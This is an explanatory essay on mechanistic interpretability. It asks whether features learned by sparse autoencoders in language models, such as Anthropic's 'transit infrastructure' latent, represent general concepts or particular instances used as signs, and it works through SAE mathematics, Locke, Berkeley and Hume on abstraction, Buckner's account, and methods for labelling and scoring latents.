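# Whether learned model features express general concepts or particular instances used as signs

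## What is a learned feature, and how do researchers find one?

A learned feature is a structure in a neural network's internal activity that researchers take to represent some property of the input, such as being in French, mentioning a bridge, or containing a bug in its code. The structure is usually a direction in a space of numbers. Features form during training rather than being written by programmers, so researchers have to look for them afterwards. Most of this work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained network does in terms of its internal computations. Researchers name the candidate features they find, very often after general concepts.

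In 2024 a team at the AI company Anthropic extracted millions of such candidates from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). They named one "transit infrastructure" and wrote that it activates on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. They printed five of the twenty passages that activated it most strongly. All five are about crossings over or under something: a bridge that every train line has to cross, an underwater tunnel between Oakland and San Francisco, the approaches to bridges and tunnels, an aqueduct on the way to Wrexham, and the Transbay Tube.

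The name could therefore mean two things. The network may have picked out what trains, ferries and tunnels have in common, with the candidate active wherever that is present. Or it may represent something more particular, a bridge or tunnel with traffic on it, which stands for the wider class because other kinds of transit resemble it or appear in the same texts. Either would produce a list of passages much like this one, and five passages are far too few to tell which is correct.

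### Activation vectors and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token position, called the activation vector. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running sum at each position, called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, that no operation in the residual stream singles out its individual coordinates. There is therefore no reason to expect any single number in the vector to mean anything by itself. If these vectors represent a concept, they may do so along any direction.

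The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions. If it holds, adding a concept's direction to an activation vector should shift the model's behaviour towards the concept, and the projection of an activation vector onto that direction (how far the vector reaches along it) should measure how strongly the concept is present. For example, suppose a network represents a ball as the two-number vector (0, 1) and a pink ball as (4, 4). Under the hypothesis, the difference, (4, 3), is the direction for pink, whatever the object. If an elephant is (−2, 5), a pink elephant should therefore be (2, 8). Scaled to length 1, the pink direction is (0.8, 0.6). Making the object pink increases its projection onto this direction by 5 in both cases, from 0.6 to 5.6 for the ball and from 1.4 to 6.4 for the elephant.

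The pink elephant example comes from Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, who also tested the additive idea on a network that processes images. They added the vector for a picture of an elephant to the vector for a picture of a pink ball, and compared the sum with the vector for a picture of both. Over ten further examples, the match was better than a baseline when they added the network's vectors (p < 10⁻⁵), but not when they added raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). In this small sample, then, the network produces the additivity. It is less clear how far the additivity extends. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best description of all concepts, from a weak one, in which they work for some. They list many counterexamples to the strong version, including features that spread over several interacting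 subspaces, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

### More features than dimensions

The simplest directions to inspect are the single neurons of a layer, but researchers found early on that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

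A possible explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. In one case, five features had to fit into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, training kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, the network stored more than two, with some interference between them. A purely linear version never did this, because superposition needs a nonlinear step that filters out small amounts of noise.

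The scheme works only if features are rarely active together. In a simple case, five features have directions spread evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the projection is 1 on its own direction, 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the other two. A filter that sets everything below 0.4 to zero leaves only the active feature. If two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, the projection on each of their directions is only 0.19, so the filter removes both. It keeps the direction between them, where the projection is 0.62, even though that feature is absent. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for a great many directions that are much closer to perpendicular than these five, so the errors are smaller.

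Polysemantic neurons do not prove that superposition occurs. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because training lowers the loss, it will tend to produce the neuron with two unrelated meanings, even without superposition. As Barez and colleagues stress, superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

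### The sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis is roughly right, an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers try to recover that list by training a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They run the language model over a large body of text, save its activation vectors at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each vector using only a few of its many units, called latents. Researchers often call latents "features", but a given latent may or may not match a feature of the language model.

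The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes one number for each latent *i* from the activation vector *x*:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, gives each latent a direction dᵢ and adds the directions up in proportion to the latents' activations:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

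where c is a constant vector. The latents and their directions together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers so as to lower a loss, which in the version of Templeton and colleagues is the average over many activation vectors of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, an L1 penalty whose weight is set by λ. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because otherwise the SAE could lower it without becoming sparser, by making every activation smaller and every direction longer. The penalty does not simply count the active latents because small adjustments of the weights leave that count unchanged, so it would provide no gradient for training.

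A case with two-number activation vectors and three latents can be done by hand. Suppose that texts about bridges produce (3, 0), texts about San Francisco produce (0, 4), and texts about a bridge in San Francisco produce (3, 4). Let training have arrived at these values, with c = 0:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Constant | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
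| 3 | (2, 2) | −9 | (0.6, 0.8) |

For the input (3, 0), the encoder computes 3, −6 and −3. ReLU turns these into 3, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0), so latent 1 alone reconstructs the input exactly. Similarly, (0, 4) activates only latent 2. For (3, 4), the encoder computes −1, −2 and 5, so only latent 3 is active, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). With λ = 0.1, the loss on (3, 4) is 0.5. Activating latents 1 and 2 at strengths 3 and 4 would produce the same vector, but the penalty would raise the loss to 0.7.

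A dictionary therefore has a lower loss if its "bridge" latent stays at zero for a text about the Golden Gate Bridge. The vector can be described exactly either as a combination of two broader latents or as one narrower latent, so the sparsity penalty decides between them. Neither term of the loss measures which of the two a person would call the concept.

The same example shows a known defect of the L1 penalty. If latent 3 dropped from 5 to 4.95, the reconstruction error would rise by 0.0025 and the penalty would fall by 0.005, so training pulls activations below their proper size. Newer variants are mostly designed to avoid this shrinkage. A Top-K SAE has no L1 penalty. Instead, it keeps the K largest encoder outputs and sets the others to zero, with K commonly between 32 and 150 according to Barez and colleagues. With K = 1, the three inputs above would activate the same latents as before.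 Batch Top-K applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues started from a layer of 512 neurons and examined 4,096 latents in detail. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors, so up to 35% of it may lie outside the dictionary. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

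Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that a successful training run yields a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the training data well, but does not show that this set is the only one. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had already left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought the recurrence of similar latents across models supported the first view. Other critics doubt that SAEs improve on much simpler methods.

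### Probes start from a label

An SAE's latents have no labels after training, so a person or another language model has to read the texts that activate a latent and write a label for it. With a linear probe, researchers choose a property first, such as whether a word is a noun, and collect examples that people have labelled for it. They then train a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict the label from the activation vector x. The probe computes w · x + b and converts the result into a probability.

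With the earlier pink direction as w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −3, such a probe puts the probability of being pink at 0.08 for the ball, 0.93 for the pink ball, 0.17 for the elephant and 0.97 for the pink elephant. Training on balls alone could have produced this probe, and it works on elephants only because the invented numbers fit the linear representation hypothesis exactly.

Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs for exploration, when researchers don't yet know what there is to find, and probes or other supervised methods when the concept is already fixed. The drawback of a probe is that the researcher supplies the concept. Training will find a direction whenever the labelled groups are separable, even if something other than the concept separates them, and a high score does not show that the network uses that direction.

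### Vehicle and content

Researchers use the word "feature" both for something in the network and for something in the world. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two uses with a standard distinction from the philosophy of representation. The vehicle is the internal structure that represents something, such as a direction in activation space, and the content is what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Which vehicles a network uses and what they represent are separate questions.

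Researchers still use the word "feature" in different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space, and so as vehicles. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data and calls the corresponding direction a "feature vector". Joshi and colleagues treat features most strictly as vehicles. They define a feature simply as a subspace, and require further evidence to establish whether it means anything.

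The vehicle for "transit infrastructure" is clearly identified as one latent, with a known direction, in one SAE. Its content is still in doubt, because a single direction could be active for bridges, tunnels and ferries either if its content is what they share or if its content is a typical crossing and a ferry is close enough. Williams and colleagues illustrate the general problem by asking what makes a representation about cats, rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers disagree on whether the answer lies in the inputs that activate the vehicle, the behaviour it leads to, or something else.

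Barez and colleagues' working definition of a feature is a geometric structure (the vehicle) whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to," the presence or expression of a concept (the content). *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts a similar pair of conditions from Freiesleben. In his example, a part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer add once it is removed. The causal condition excludes directions that merely correlate with the concept in the data, but it doesn't guarantee that only one direction represents the concept. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that controls whether a model refuses requests may be only one of several structures that represent refusal.

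The definition also doesn't fix how broad the concept is. Ronge and colleagues recount that Templeton and colleagues held the transit latent at five times its maximum activation and asked the model for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street. The intervention changed the answer from walking to walking across the bridge. Because the latent predicts text about transit and changes what the model writes about getting somewhere, it could reasonably be called a feature for transit infrastructure, but it could at least as reasonably be called a feature for bridges. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a unit of information that one can identify across different instances, but they do not require the structure in the network to be active for every instance, or only for those instances. If the latent stood for transit in general, one would expect the same intervention to sometimes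 produce a bus or a ferry, and a single answer with a bridge in it cannot rule that out.

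## What would make a feature general rather than particular?

Whether the transit latent represents transit or bridges depends partly on what it takes for anything to represent a whole class. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, mostly in relation to human ideas. People perceive only particular things, such as one ferry or one tunnel, but they think and talk about ferries and tunnels in general. A language model is in a similar position because its training data consists of particular texts.

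### Locke: keep what the instances share

The English philosopher John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), held that general words are signs of general ideas, and that people make these ideas by leaving things out. A child starts with ideas of particular people, such as its nurse and its mother. Later it notices that many other things resemble them in shape and other qualities, and it forms an idea of what they all have in common and calls it "man". It does this by leaving out of its ideas of Peter, James, Mary and Jane whatever is peculiar to each, without adding anything new. If it also leaves out the human shape, and keeps a body, life, sense and spontaneous motion, it arrives at "animal". By leaving out more, it reaches "body" and finally "thing".

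This amounts to comparing lists of properties and keeping the ones they share. An equilateral triangle has three straight sides, all equal, and a scalene triangle has three straight sides, no two equal. The shared property, having three straight sides, is not contradictory.

Later in the same *Essay*, Locke described the result differently. He used the example of a triangle to show that particular ideas come first and that abstract ones take effort. He wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor isosceles nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". He called it something imperfect that cannot exist, in which parts of inconsistent ideas are put together.

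The word "none" fits the overlap, which leaves out properties the triangles don't share, but the word "all" does not fit. According to UC Davis' course notes, *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, it is not at all clear why Locke departed from his earlier account. Tillas (2014), in *How Do Ideas Become General in their Signification?*, suggests a more charitable wording, in which the idea itself is none of the three kinds of triangle but can represent all three.

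Tillas also describes a problem separate from the triangle passage. To form the idea of white, a person has to compare experiences of white things, such as chalk and snow. Something must first select those experiences from all the others. If the person selects them because they are white, they already have the idea that the comparison is supposed to produce.

### Berkeley and Hume: let one instance stand for the rest

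The Irish philosopher George Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), denied that anyone has the kind of abstract ideas Locke described. Whenever he imagined a hand, it had some particular shape and colour, and any man he imagined was tall, short or middle-sized. He could imagine a nose apart from the rest of the face, since the two can exist separately, but he could not imagine colour without extension, since colour always extends over something. He also thought it absurd that children should have to form difficult abstract ideas before they could chat about their sweets and toys.

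Tillas points out that the argument from imagination works only if ideas are something like pictures. A picture of a triangle has to show definite angles, but a description can leave them out, as "a figure with three straight sides" does.

Berkeley held that a particular idea becomes general by standing for all others of the same sort. A geometer showing how to cut a line in half may draw a black line an inch long. That line is particular, but the geometer uses it to represent every line. On this account, generality is a relation between a sign and the things it represents, so we can't tell whether a sign is general by examining it alone.

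He considered the objection that a proof about one triangle might hold only for that triangle. A triangle might have angles of 90, 45 and 45 degrees, for example. Measuring them shows only that this triangle's angles sum to 180 degrees. The usual proof starts with a line through one corner, parallel to the opposite side. The triangle's angle at that corner and the two angles on either side of it make up a straight line, so they sum to 180 degrees. The outer two equal the triangle's other two angles, so the triangle's angles also sum to 180 degrees. The diagram has a right angle and two equal sides, but the proof doesn't use either, so it also holds for triangles that have neither.

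Berkeley conceded that a person can consider a figure merely as triangular without attending to its particular angles. This brings him closer to Locke than his mockery suggests. They agree that a thinker must be able to ignore irrelevant details, but disagree about whether attending to part of an idea produces a separate, abstract idea.

David Hume, in *Of abstract ideas*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), praised Berkeley's view as one of the most valuable recent discoveries. His main addition was that when people hear a general word and think of one instance, custom makes them ready to recall others. Suppose someone hears "triangle", thinks of an equilateral one, and concludes that the three angles of a triangle are always equal. This is true of the triangle they have in mind, but they then recall isosceles and scalene triangles and see the mistake.

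On this view, the same idea can represent different classes at different times. In Tillas's example, a person could use the idea of a red ball to represent red balls, all balls, or all red things. The picture stays the same, and the class it represents depends on which other instances the person is ready to recall. Similarly, an idea of a bridge would represent transit if the person were ready to recall ferries and tunnels.

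Berkeley said he denied only *abstract* general ideas, not all general ideas. A representation is general if it applies to many things. Philosophers sometimes call a representation abstract because it leaves out detail, as Locke did, but they also call things abstract if they are not concrete, meaning that they have no location in space and time. The number seven is abstract in this second sense, but an idea of it isn't general because it applies to only one thing. The idea of a ferry is general, although every ferry is concrete. A latent labeled "justice" may therefore respond only to courtrooms, even though its label is very abstract.

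### Sets, prototypes and exemplars

Class nominalism holds that a concept is just the set of its instances, so being a ferry is just being a member of the set of ferries. The view needs neither Locke's shared element nor Berkeley's representative instance. One attraction is that two people can settle whether they have the same concept by comparing the sets' members. Some work on SAEs treats concepts as sets for a similar reason.

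The best-known difficulty for class nominalism is that different concepts can have the same instances. If every animal with a heart also has kidneys, and the reverse, the two sets are identical, but having a heart is not the same as having kidneys. A class nominalist can reply by including merely possible animals, some of which have a heart and no kidneys. The equivalent for a language model would be to write new texts in which one property occurs without the other, even if they always occur together in the data. A second difficulty is that class nominalism seems to get the explanation backwards. One would normally say that a boat belongs to the set of ferries because it is a ferry.

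Psychologists have developed their own alternatives to shared definitions. In prototype theories, associated with Eleanor Rosch, a person represents a category by a summary of its typical features, and a new item belongs to the category to the degree that it resembles the summary. In exemplar theories, the person stores individual instances and compares a new item with each of them. Suppose that the known instances of a category have sizes 0 and 10, and that similarity is e^(−d), where d is the difference in size. The prototype is the average, 5. A new item of size 5 has a similarity of 1 to the prototype, but its similarities to the two stored instances add up to 0.013. A new item of size 10 has a similarity of 0.007 to the prototype, but its similarities to the stored instances add up to about 1. A prototype is a single summary, like Locke's general idea, but it includes a typical size,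 which Locke would leave out. Exemplars are closer to Berkeley's and Hume's view because they are particular instances.

### Buckner's attempt to combine the accounts

Cameron Buckner argues in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) that deep convolutional networks can reconcile Locke with Berkeley and Hume. These networks, which mostly process images, apply the same small detectors at every position and combine the results over many layers. Buckner claims that this design shows how a mind could form general categories from experience.

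Buckner starts with two problems. Locke has to explain how anyone can form a representation of a category when experience supplies only particular examples with incompatible properties, such as equilateral and scalene triangles. Berkeley and Hume have to explain how the mind produces suitable examples to stand for a category. To reason about triangles, a person needs sufficiently varied examples and must use only their relevant properties, which seems to require already having some grasp of what a triangle is. Hume attributed the choice of examples to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul", which is the source of the word "magic" in Buckner's title.

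Following the philosopher Christopher Gauker, Buckner calls Locke's account abstraction-as-subtraction, because it leaves out whatever the instances don't share. He calls Berkeley and Hume's account abstraction-as-representation, because a particular instance represents the category. Buckner adds another approach from logic and mathematics, which defines an abstract property as one that stays the same under a range of transformations. For example, the number of apples in a bowl is the same whatever order they are counted in. Perfect invariance works well for numbers but not for chairs, because it is hard to find a property that all chairs, and only chairs, have.

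His solution is to treat invariance as a matter of degree. A photograph of a cat from the front may have less in common, pixel by pixel, with one of the same cat from behind than with one of a dog from the front. Angle, size and position are sources of nuisance variation, as are pitch and duration for sounds. Such variation is irrelevant to a category but makes it harder to recognise. A system can recognise cats without making all pictures of cats identical, as long as it makes them more similar to each other than to pictures of dogs.

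For example, suppose two numbers describe a picture of an animal, the first measuring how dog-like the animal looks and the second the angle of the view. A cat from the front is (0, 0), a dog from the front is (1, 0), and a cat from behind is (0, 4). The first cat is 1 away from the dog and 4 away from the other cat. If a layer of the network divides the second number by ten, the cat from behind moves to (0, 0.4), and the two cats are closer to each other than either is to the dog. In real images, no single number gives the angle. Buckner borrows a comparison from neuroscience, in which the categories are like sheets of paper crumpled together into a ball, and each layer unfolds them a little further.

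Convolutional networks make features more general by alternating two operations. Filters detect a feature, such as a vertical edge, at particular positions. Pooling units then take the outputs of several neighbouring filters and, in the most common version, pass on only the largest. If an edge produces the outputs (0, 0.9, 0, 0) in one image and (0, 0, 0, 0.9) in another, where it has shifted slightly, the pooling unit passes on 0.9 both times. The next layer can then use the edge without depending on its exact position. Buckner argues that pooling units perform the "leaving out" for which Locke never specified a mechanism. Later layers can repeat the process with angles, then shapes, then whole objects.

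He therefore defines abstraction for features of any kind. For a given range of classification tasks, one format of representation is more abstract than another if it is more tolerant of the nuisance variation in those tasks. So abstraction is relative to a set of tasks and comes in degrees.

The evidence for this move from examples to categories was good by the standards of 2018. Buckner cites a collection of 11,530 training and validation photographs with 20 classes of object, of which chairs were the hardest to recognise. Various convolutional networks reached accuracies of 50 to 70% on them without being given a definition of a chair. But a small amount of added noise, barely visible to a person, could make the same networks confidently assign an image to the wrong class. Buckner argues that such images lie outside what he wants to explain because they don't occur naturally, but they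 show that a network can tolerate changes of position and angle and still fail on a change that people would find far more trivial.

Going back from a category to examples should solve the problem for Berkeley and Hume. If the network retains where each example lies within its category, running the transformations in reverse could restore the details. Buckner reports that researchers found more accessible information about nuisance variables in the deepest layers than in the raw input, and that networks had generated plausible new chairs seen from many angles. But some transformations are easier to reverse than others. One can multiply the second number for the cat by ten again, whereas the pooling unit's 0.9 does not reveal where the edge was. The methods Buckner describes fill in what is missing using assumptions about likely images or extra layers that researchers train separately. Because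 some of the detail in the examples comes from these additions, going from a category to examples supports his view less strongly than going from examples to a category.

Buckner's mechanism doesn't carry over directly to language models, because a standard transformer has no pooling layers of this kind. His definition still applies, and for text the nuisance variables would include wording, script and language.

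### Is similarity enough?

An older objection applies to any account that builds concepts out of similarities. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, raised it against empiricist theories of abstraction in his *Logical Investigations*. A red triangle, for example, is similar to a red square in one way and to a green triangle in another, so it belongs to two groups of similar things. To distinguish the groups, one has to specify the respect in which their members are alike, namely being red or being triangular. If a theory explains that respect by further similarities, the same question arises about those, and so on without end. If it assumes the respect, it assumes the concept it set out to explain.

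Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, later made the related point that one must know what it would be for two contents to be the same before calling them similar, but need not understand similarity to understand sameness. Concepts also have to stay the same from one thought to the next to support logical inference. From "all ferries float" and "this is a ferry" it follows that this floats, but only if "ferry" has the same meaning in both sentences, since similar meanings would not guarantee the conclusion.

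The philosopher W. V. Quine emphasised a different ability, telling one object from another of the same kind. Someone who can only recognise something ferry-like in a scene cannot yet say whether it contains one ferry or two, or whether this is the same ferry as yesterday. Quine thought this requires words or symbols for identity and quantity, such as "same", "another" and "all".

How much this weakens Buckner's argument depends on what he has to explain. He limits the argument to how an individual system sorts things into categories, and explicitly doesn't claim that networks have concepts in the stricter sense that requires objective standards of correctness and agreement between people. In the networks he describes, the grouping starts with people's labels for the training photographs, which determined which similarities mattered. This answers the worry about circularity for the network,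 but only by relying on people who already had the concept of a chair. A language model gets no such labels in its initial training, but it gets some of the same help because its texts contain the word "ferry" wherever writers chose to use it.

Quine's point is harder to answer at the level of single features. Suppose a latent fires on every passage about ferries and on nothing else. Its activation alone would not show whether a passage is about one ferry or two, or whether a second mention refers to the same boat. A language model that gets this right must use more than that latent. A perfect match between a latent and a category would be evidence that the model can recognise the category, but not that the latent does everything the word "ferry" does in a person's reasoning.

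### What each account predicts of a network

Abstraction-as-subtraction is easier to defend for networks than it was for mental images. Berkeley could not imagine a colour without a shape, but the pink direction in the earlier example doesn't include a shape. A follower of Berkeley might answer that the network never computes this direction in isolation, since every activation vector comes from a particular input. But a later layer can project the whole vector onto the pink direction. This is much like considering a figure merely as triangular, which Berkeley allowed.

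If a feature represents what all instances share, its activation should not depend on anything else. It should therefore stay roughly the same when the wording, script or language changes but the concept doesn't, and also from one instance to another. These requirements are separate, because a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge could respond equally well in twenty languages and still represent only one bridge. Translating a passage tests the first requirement, and replacing the bridge in it with a ferry tests the second.

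No published work seems to apply Berkeley's account to SAE latents, so its predictions for them have to be inferred. On this account, a latent can have a particular content, such as a bridge, and still be general, as long as later computation treats it as standing for the whole class. One sign of this would be that the latent fires on text about public transport in general that mentions no bridge, much as a person reasoning about triangles thinks of a particular one.

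Four possible contents of the transit latent then lead to different expectations:

| What the latent represents | A train on a bridge in San Francisco | A ferry to a small island, in French | Public transport in general | A restaurant in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all transit shares | active | active | active | silent |
| A bridge, standing for transit | active | weak or silent | active | silent |
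| Bridges only | active | silent | silent | silent |
| Names of large cities | active | silent | silent | active |

All four are active on the first text, so texts like it can't distinguish them. Even the third text doesn't settle which of the two bridge rows applies. A latent for bridges might activate on discussions of public transport only because the two topics often occur together, without the model using the bridge as a sign for anything.

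Whether a feature is general or particular depends on how later layers use it. Suppose the first of two numbers measures how much something carries passengers and the second measures how far it rises above the ground, so that a bridge is (5, 2) and a tunnel is (5, −2). A later layer that uses only the first number gets 5 for both, so its result for the bridge also holds for the tunnel, just as Berkeley's proof holds for triangles without a right angle. A layer that adds the two numbers gets 7 for the bridge and 3 for the tunnel, so its result depends on a detail that the two don't share. The same vector can therefore serve as a general sign for one layer and as a particular for another.

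A defender of Locke would say that the weights (1, 0) are an abstract idea, since they preserve what bridges and tunnels share and discard the rest. This seems right, so both accounts can be true of the same network. A researcher would find a bridge by examining only the activations, but something more general by examining only the weights that read them. The disagreement is then about where in the network the generality is, and an SAE trained on a single layer gives only part of the answer.

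An experiment could test for this kind of use by giving the model the premise that a storm has closed all transit, then asking whether the island ferry will run. If the latent for bridges stands for transit, removing its direction at the word "transit" should make the model worse at inferring that the ferry won't run, even though the text doesn't mention a bridge. Hume's addition suggests another test. When a prompt states that all transit infrastructure rises above the ground, latents for tunnels should become active and help the model reject the claim. If the model accepted the claim, it would be reasoning about bridges while using a more general word.

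A word could also be the particular that stands for the class. Berkeley compared words in ordinary conversation to letters in algebra, where each letter represents a quantity but nobody has to think of that quantity at every step. A latent that fires only on the word "transit" would fail most tests of invariance, but it could still be general in Berkeley's sense if later layers used it to reach correct conclusions about ferries and tunnels.

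A mere correlate meets neither condition, but it can appear to. If the latent represents the names of large cities, it will pass many translation tests, because "San Francisco" is the same in French. It may also affect what the model writes about transit, since a large city is a reason to expect trains. It should fail on text that has only one of the two properties, firing for the restaurant but not for the island ferry. Removing it should also have little effect on the model's reasoning about transit outside large cities.

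Under class nominalism, a latent matches the concept of transit if it fires on all and only the instances of transit. This implies nothing about how the network works, so a correlate that happened to have the right extension would count as a match. The choice of texts is therefore crucial, because a collection with nothing about restaurants or island ferries could make "large cities" and "transit" look like the same concept.

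Prototype theories also complicate the table. If a network represents transit by a typical case, activation should be highest for typical instances and fall off gradually for the others. A latent could then respond weakly to a ferry and still cover all of transit. Passages with weaker activations would therefore be more informative than the five strong ones that Templeton and colleagues printed, particularly if ferries far from any bridge still activated the latent more than bridges without traffic.

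## How does a feature get its name, and what does the name claim?

To call a latent "transit infrastructure" is to claim that it fires on transit of all kinds, and perhaps on nothing else, across many texts that nobody has read. How far to trust this claim depends on the sample of texts used to choose the label and on the tests that researchers ran afterwards.

### From activations to a label

An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to label by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to write labels for neurons of the much older GPT-2, and most later work follows their approach. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source version for SAEs. They ran a language model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded which passages activated each latent. For each latent,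 they showed a second language model 40 of these passages, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked and the activation strengths listed, and asked it what the passages had in common. They estimate that labelling a million latents this way costs about $200.

One of their latents fires on passages such as "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "a return of responsibility". The labelling model described it as responding to prepositions and verbs for movement or change in a direction, often a return or reversal. This label is broader than the passages, which all involve going back. A sentence about a ship turning north describes a change of direction without a return, so the latent should fire on it if the label is right, but not if the latent represents only going back.

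### Scoring the label

Researchers test a label by having another language model, the scorer, predict the latent's activations from the label alone. In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent activates at each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the latent's activations on the four words "they retreat and turn" are 0, 8, 0 and 0. A scorer with the broad label might predict 0, 8, 0 and 6, because turning is also a change of direction, for a correlation of 0.73. With the label "going back", it might predict 0, 8, 0 and 0, for a correlation of 1. A prediction of 0, 4, 0 and 0 would also score 1, since correlation ignores scale.

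In detection, the scorer judges only whether a whole passage activates the latent. Suppose five of ten passages do. With the broad label, the scorer might accept all five but also two others, about a ship turning north and a change of job, and so be right on 8 of 10. With the label "the word *return*", it might accept only the two passages containing that word and be right on 7 of 10. The accuracies are similar, even though the broad label leads to false alarms and the narrow one to missed passages.

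In fuzzing, researchers mark words in each passage and ask the scorer whether the marks are in the right place. If a latent fires on "retreat" in "they were forced to retreat", a mark on "retreat" is right and a mark on "forced" is wrong. Fuzzing doesn't always show whether a label has the right context. If a latent fires on "back" only in recipes, the label "the word *back*" will do well at fuzzing, because the marked word is the right one. It will do badly at detection, because many passages that don't activate the latent also contain "back". A large gap between the two scores can therefore show that a label describes only a word when the latent also depends on the context.

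Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted their passages. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Fuzzing and detection cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, so there is little reason to prefer simulation, the older method, for large dictionaries.

### What a high score leaves open

If the labelling model sees only the strongest activations, its labels are usually short and specific. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels were better for ruling out passages that don't activate the latent, but worse for identifying those that activate it weakly. Sampling from the whole range of activations produced labels that covered more of the passages but were sometimes too broad to be informative. A test on the strongest passages alone would have hidden the specific labels' weakness on weak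 activations. Simulation scores have usually come from a mixture of the strongest passages and random ones.

Bricken and colleagues noticed that many neurons seem to have a single meaning until one looks at their weaker activations. So one of the team rated examples from across the activation range, without knowing whether they came from latents or neurons. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, with anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. But the latents' stronger activations fitted their labels better than the weaker ones did, possibly because a latent's direction is slightly off from the one the SAE should have found.

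To judge generality, it matters more whether a test includes instances of the labelled concept that don't activate the latent. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues scored each label on 100 passages that activated the latent and 100 that did not. Suppose the transit latent fires only on bridges. A scorer given the label "transit infrastructure" would accept all 100 bridge passages and reject random passages about recipes or football. If one random passage in a thousand mentions transit without a bridge, a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including such a passage. "Transit infrastructure" and "bridges" would therefore usually both score 100%. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-activating passages needs more work.

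Tests with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages also make labels look more useful for finding activations than they are. A typical latent in their SAEs is active in fewer than one context in 10,000. Suppose a scorer accepts 90% of activating passages and 1% of the others. Its accuracy on the balanced test is 94.5%. But a million ordinary passages would include at most about 100 that activate the latent, and the scorer would accept 90% of those and about 10,000 others. Fewer than 1% of the passages it accepted would activate the latent.

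### The Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues checked a few labels much more thoroughly than this. The best-known is "Arabic script", the label for a latent in a one-layer language model. A program can recognise Arabic characters by their codes, so the team could compare the latent with the concept on millions of tokens without needing a language model to score it.

The team first tested specificity, meaning whether Arabic script is present when the latent is active. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share was 25% when the latent was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5, so the errors were concentrated among weaker activations, which also affect the model's output less.

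Sensitivity, meaning whether the latent is active when Arabic script is present, was weaker. In a random sample, the latent did not fire on the Arabic prefix for "the" five times, and each time another latent specific to Arabic script fired instead. When a character took up several tokens, the latent typically fired only on the last. Over 40 million tokens, its activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's output. Both false alarms and missed instances lower this correlation.

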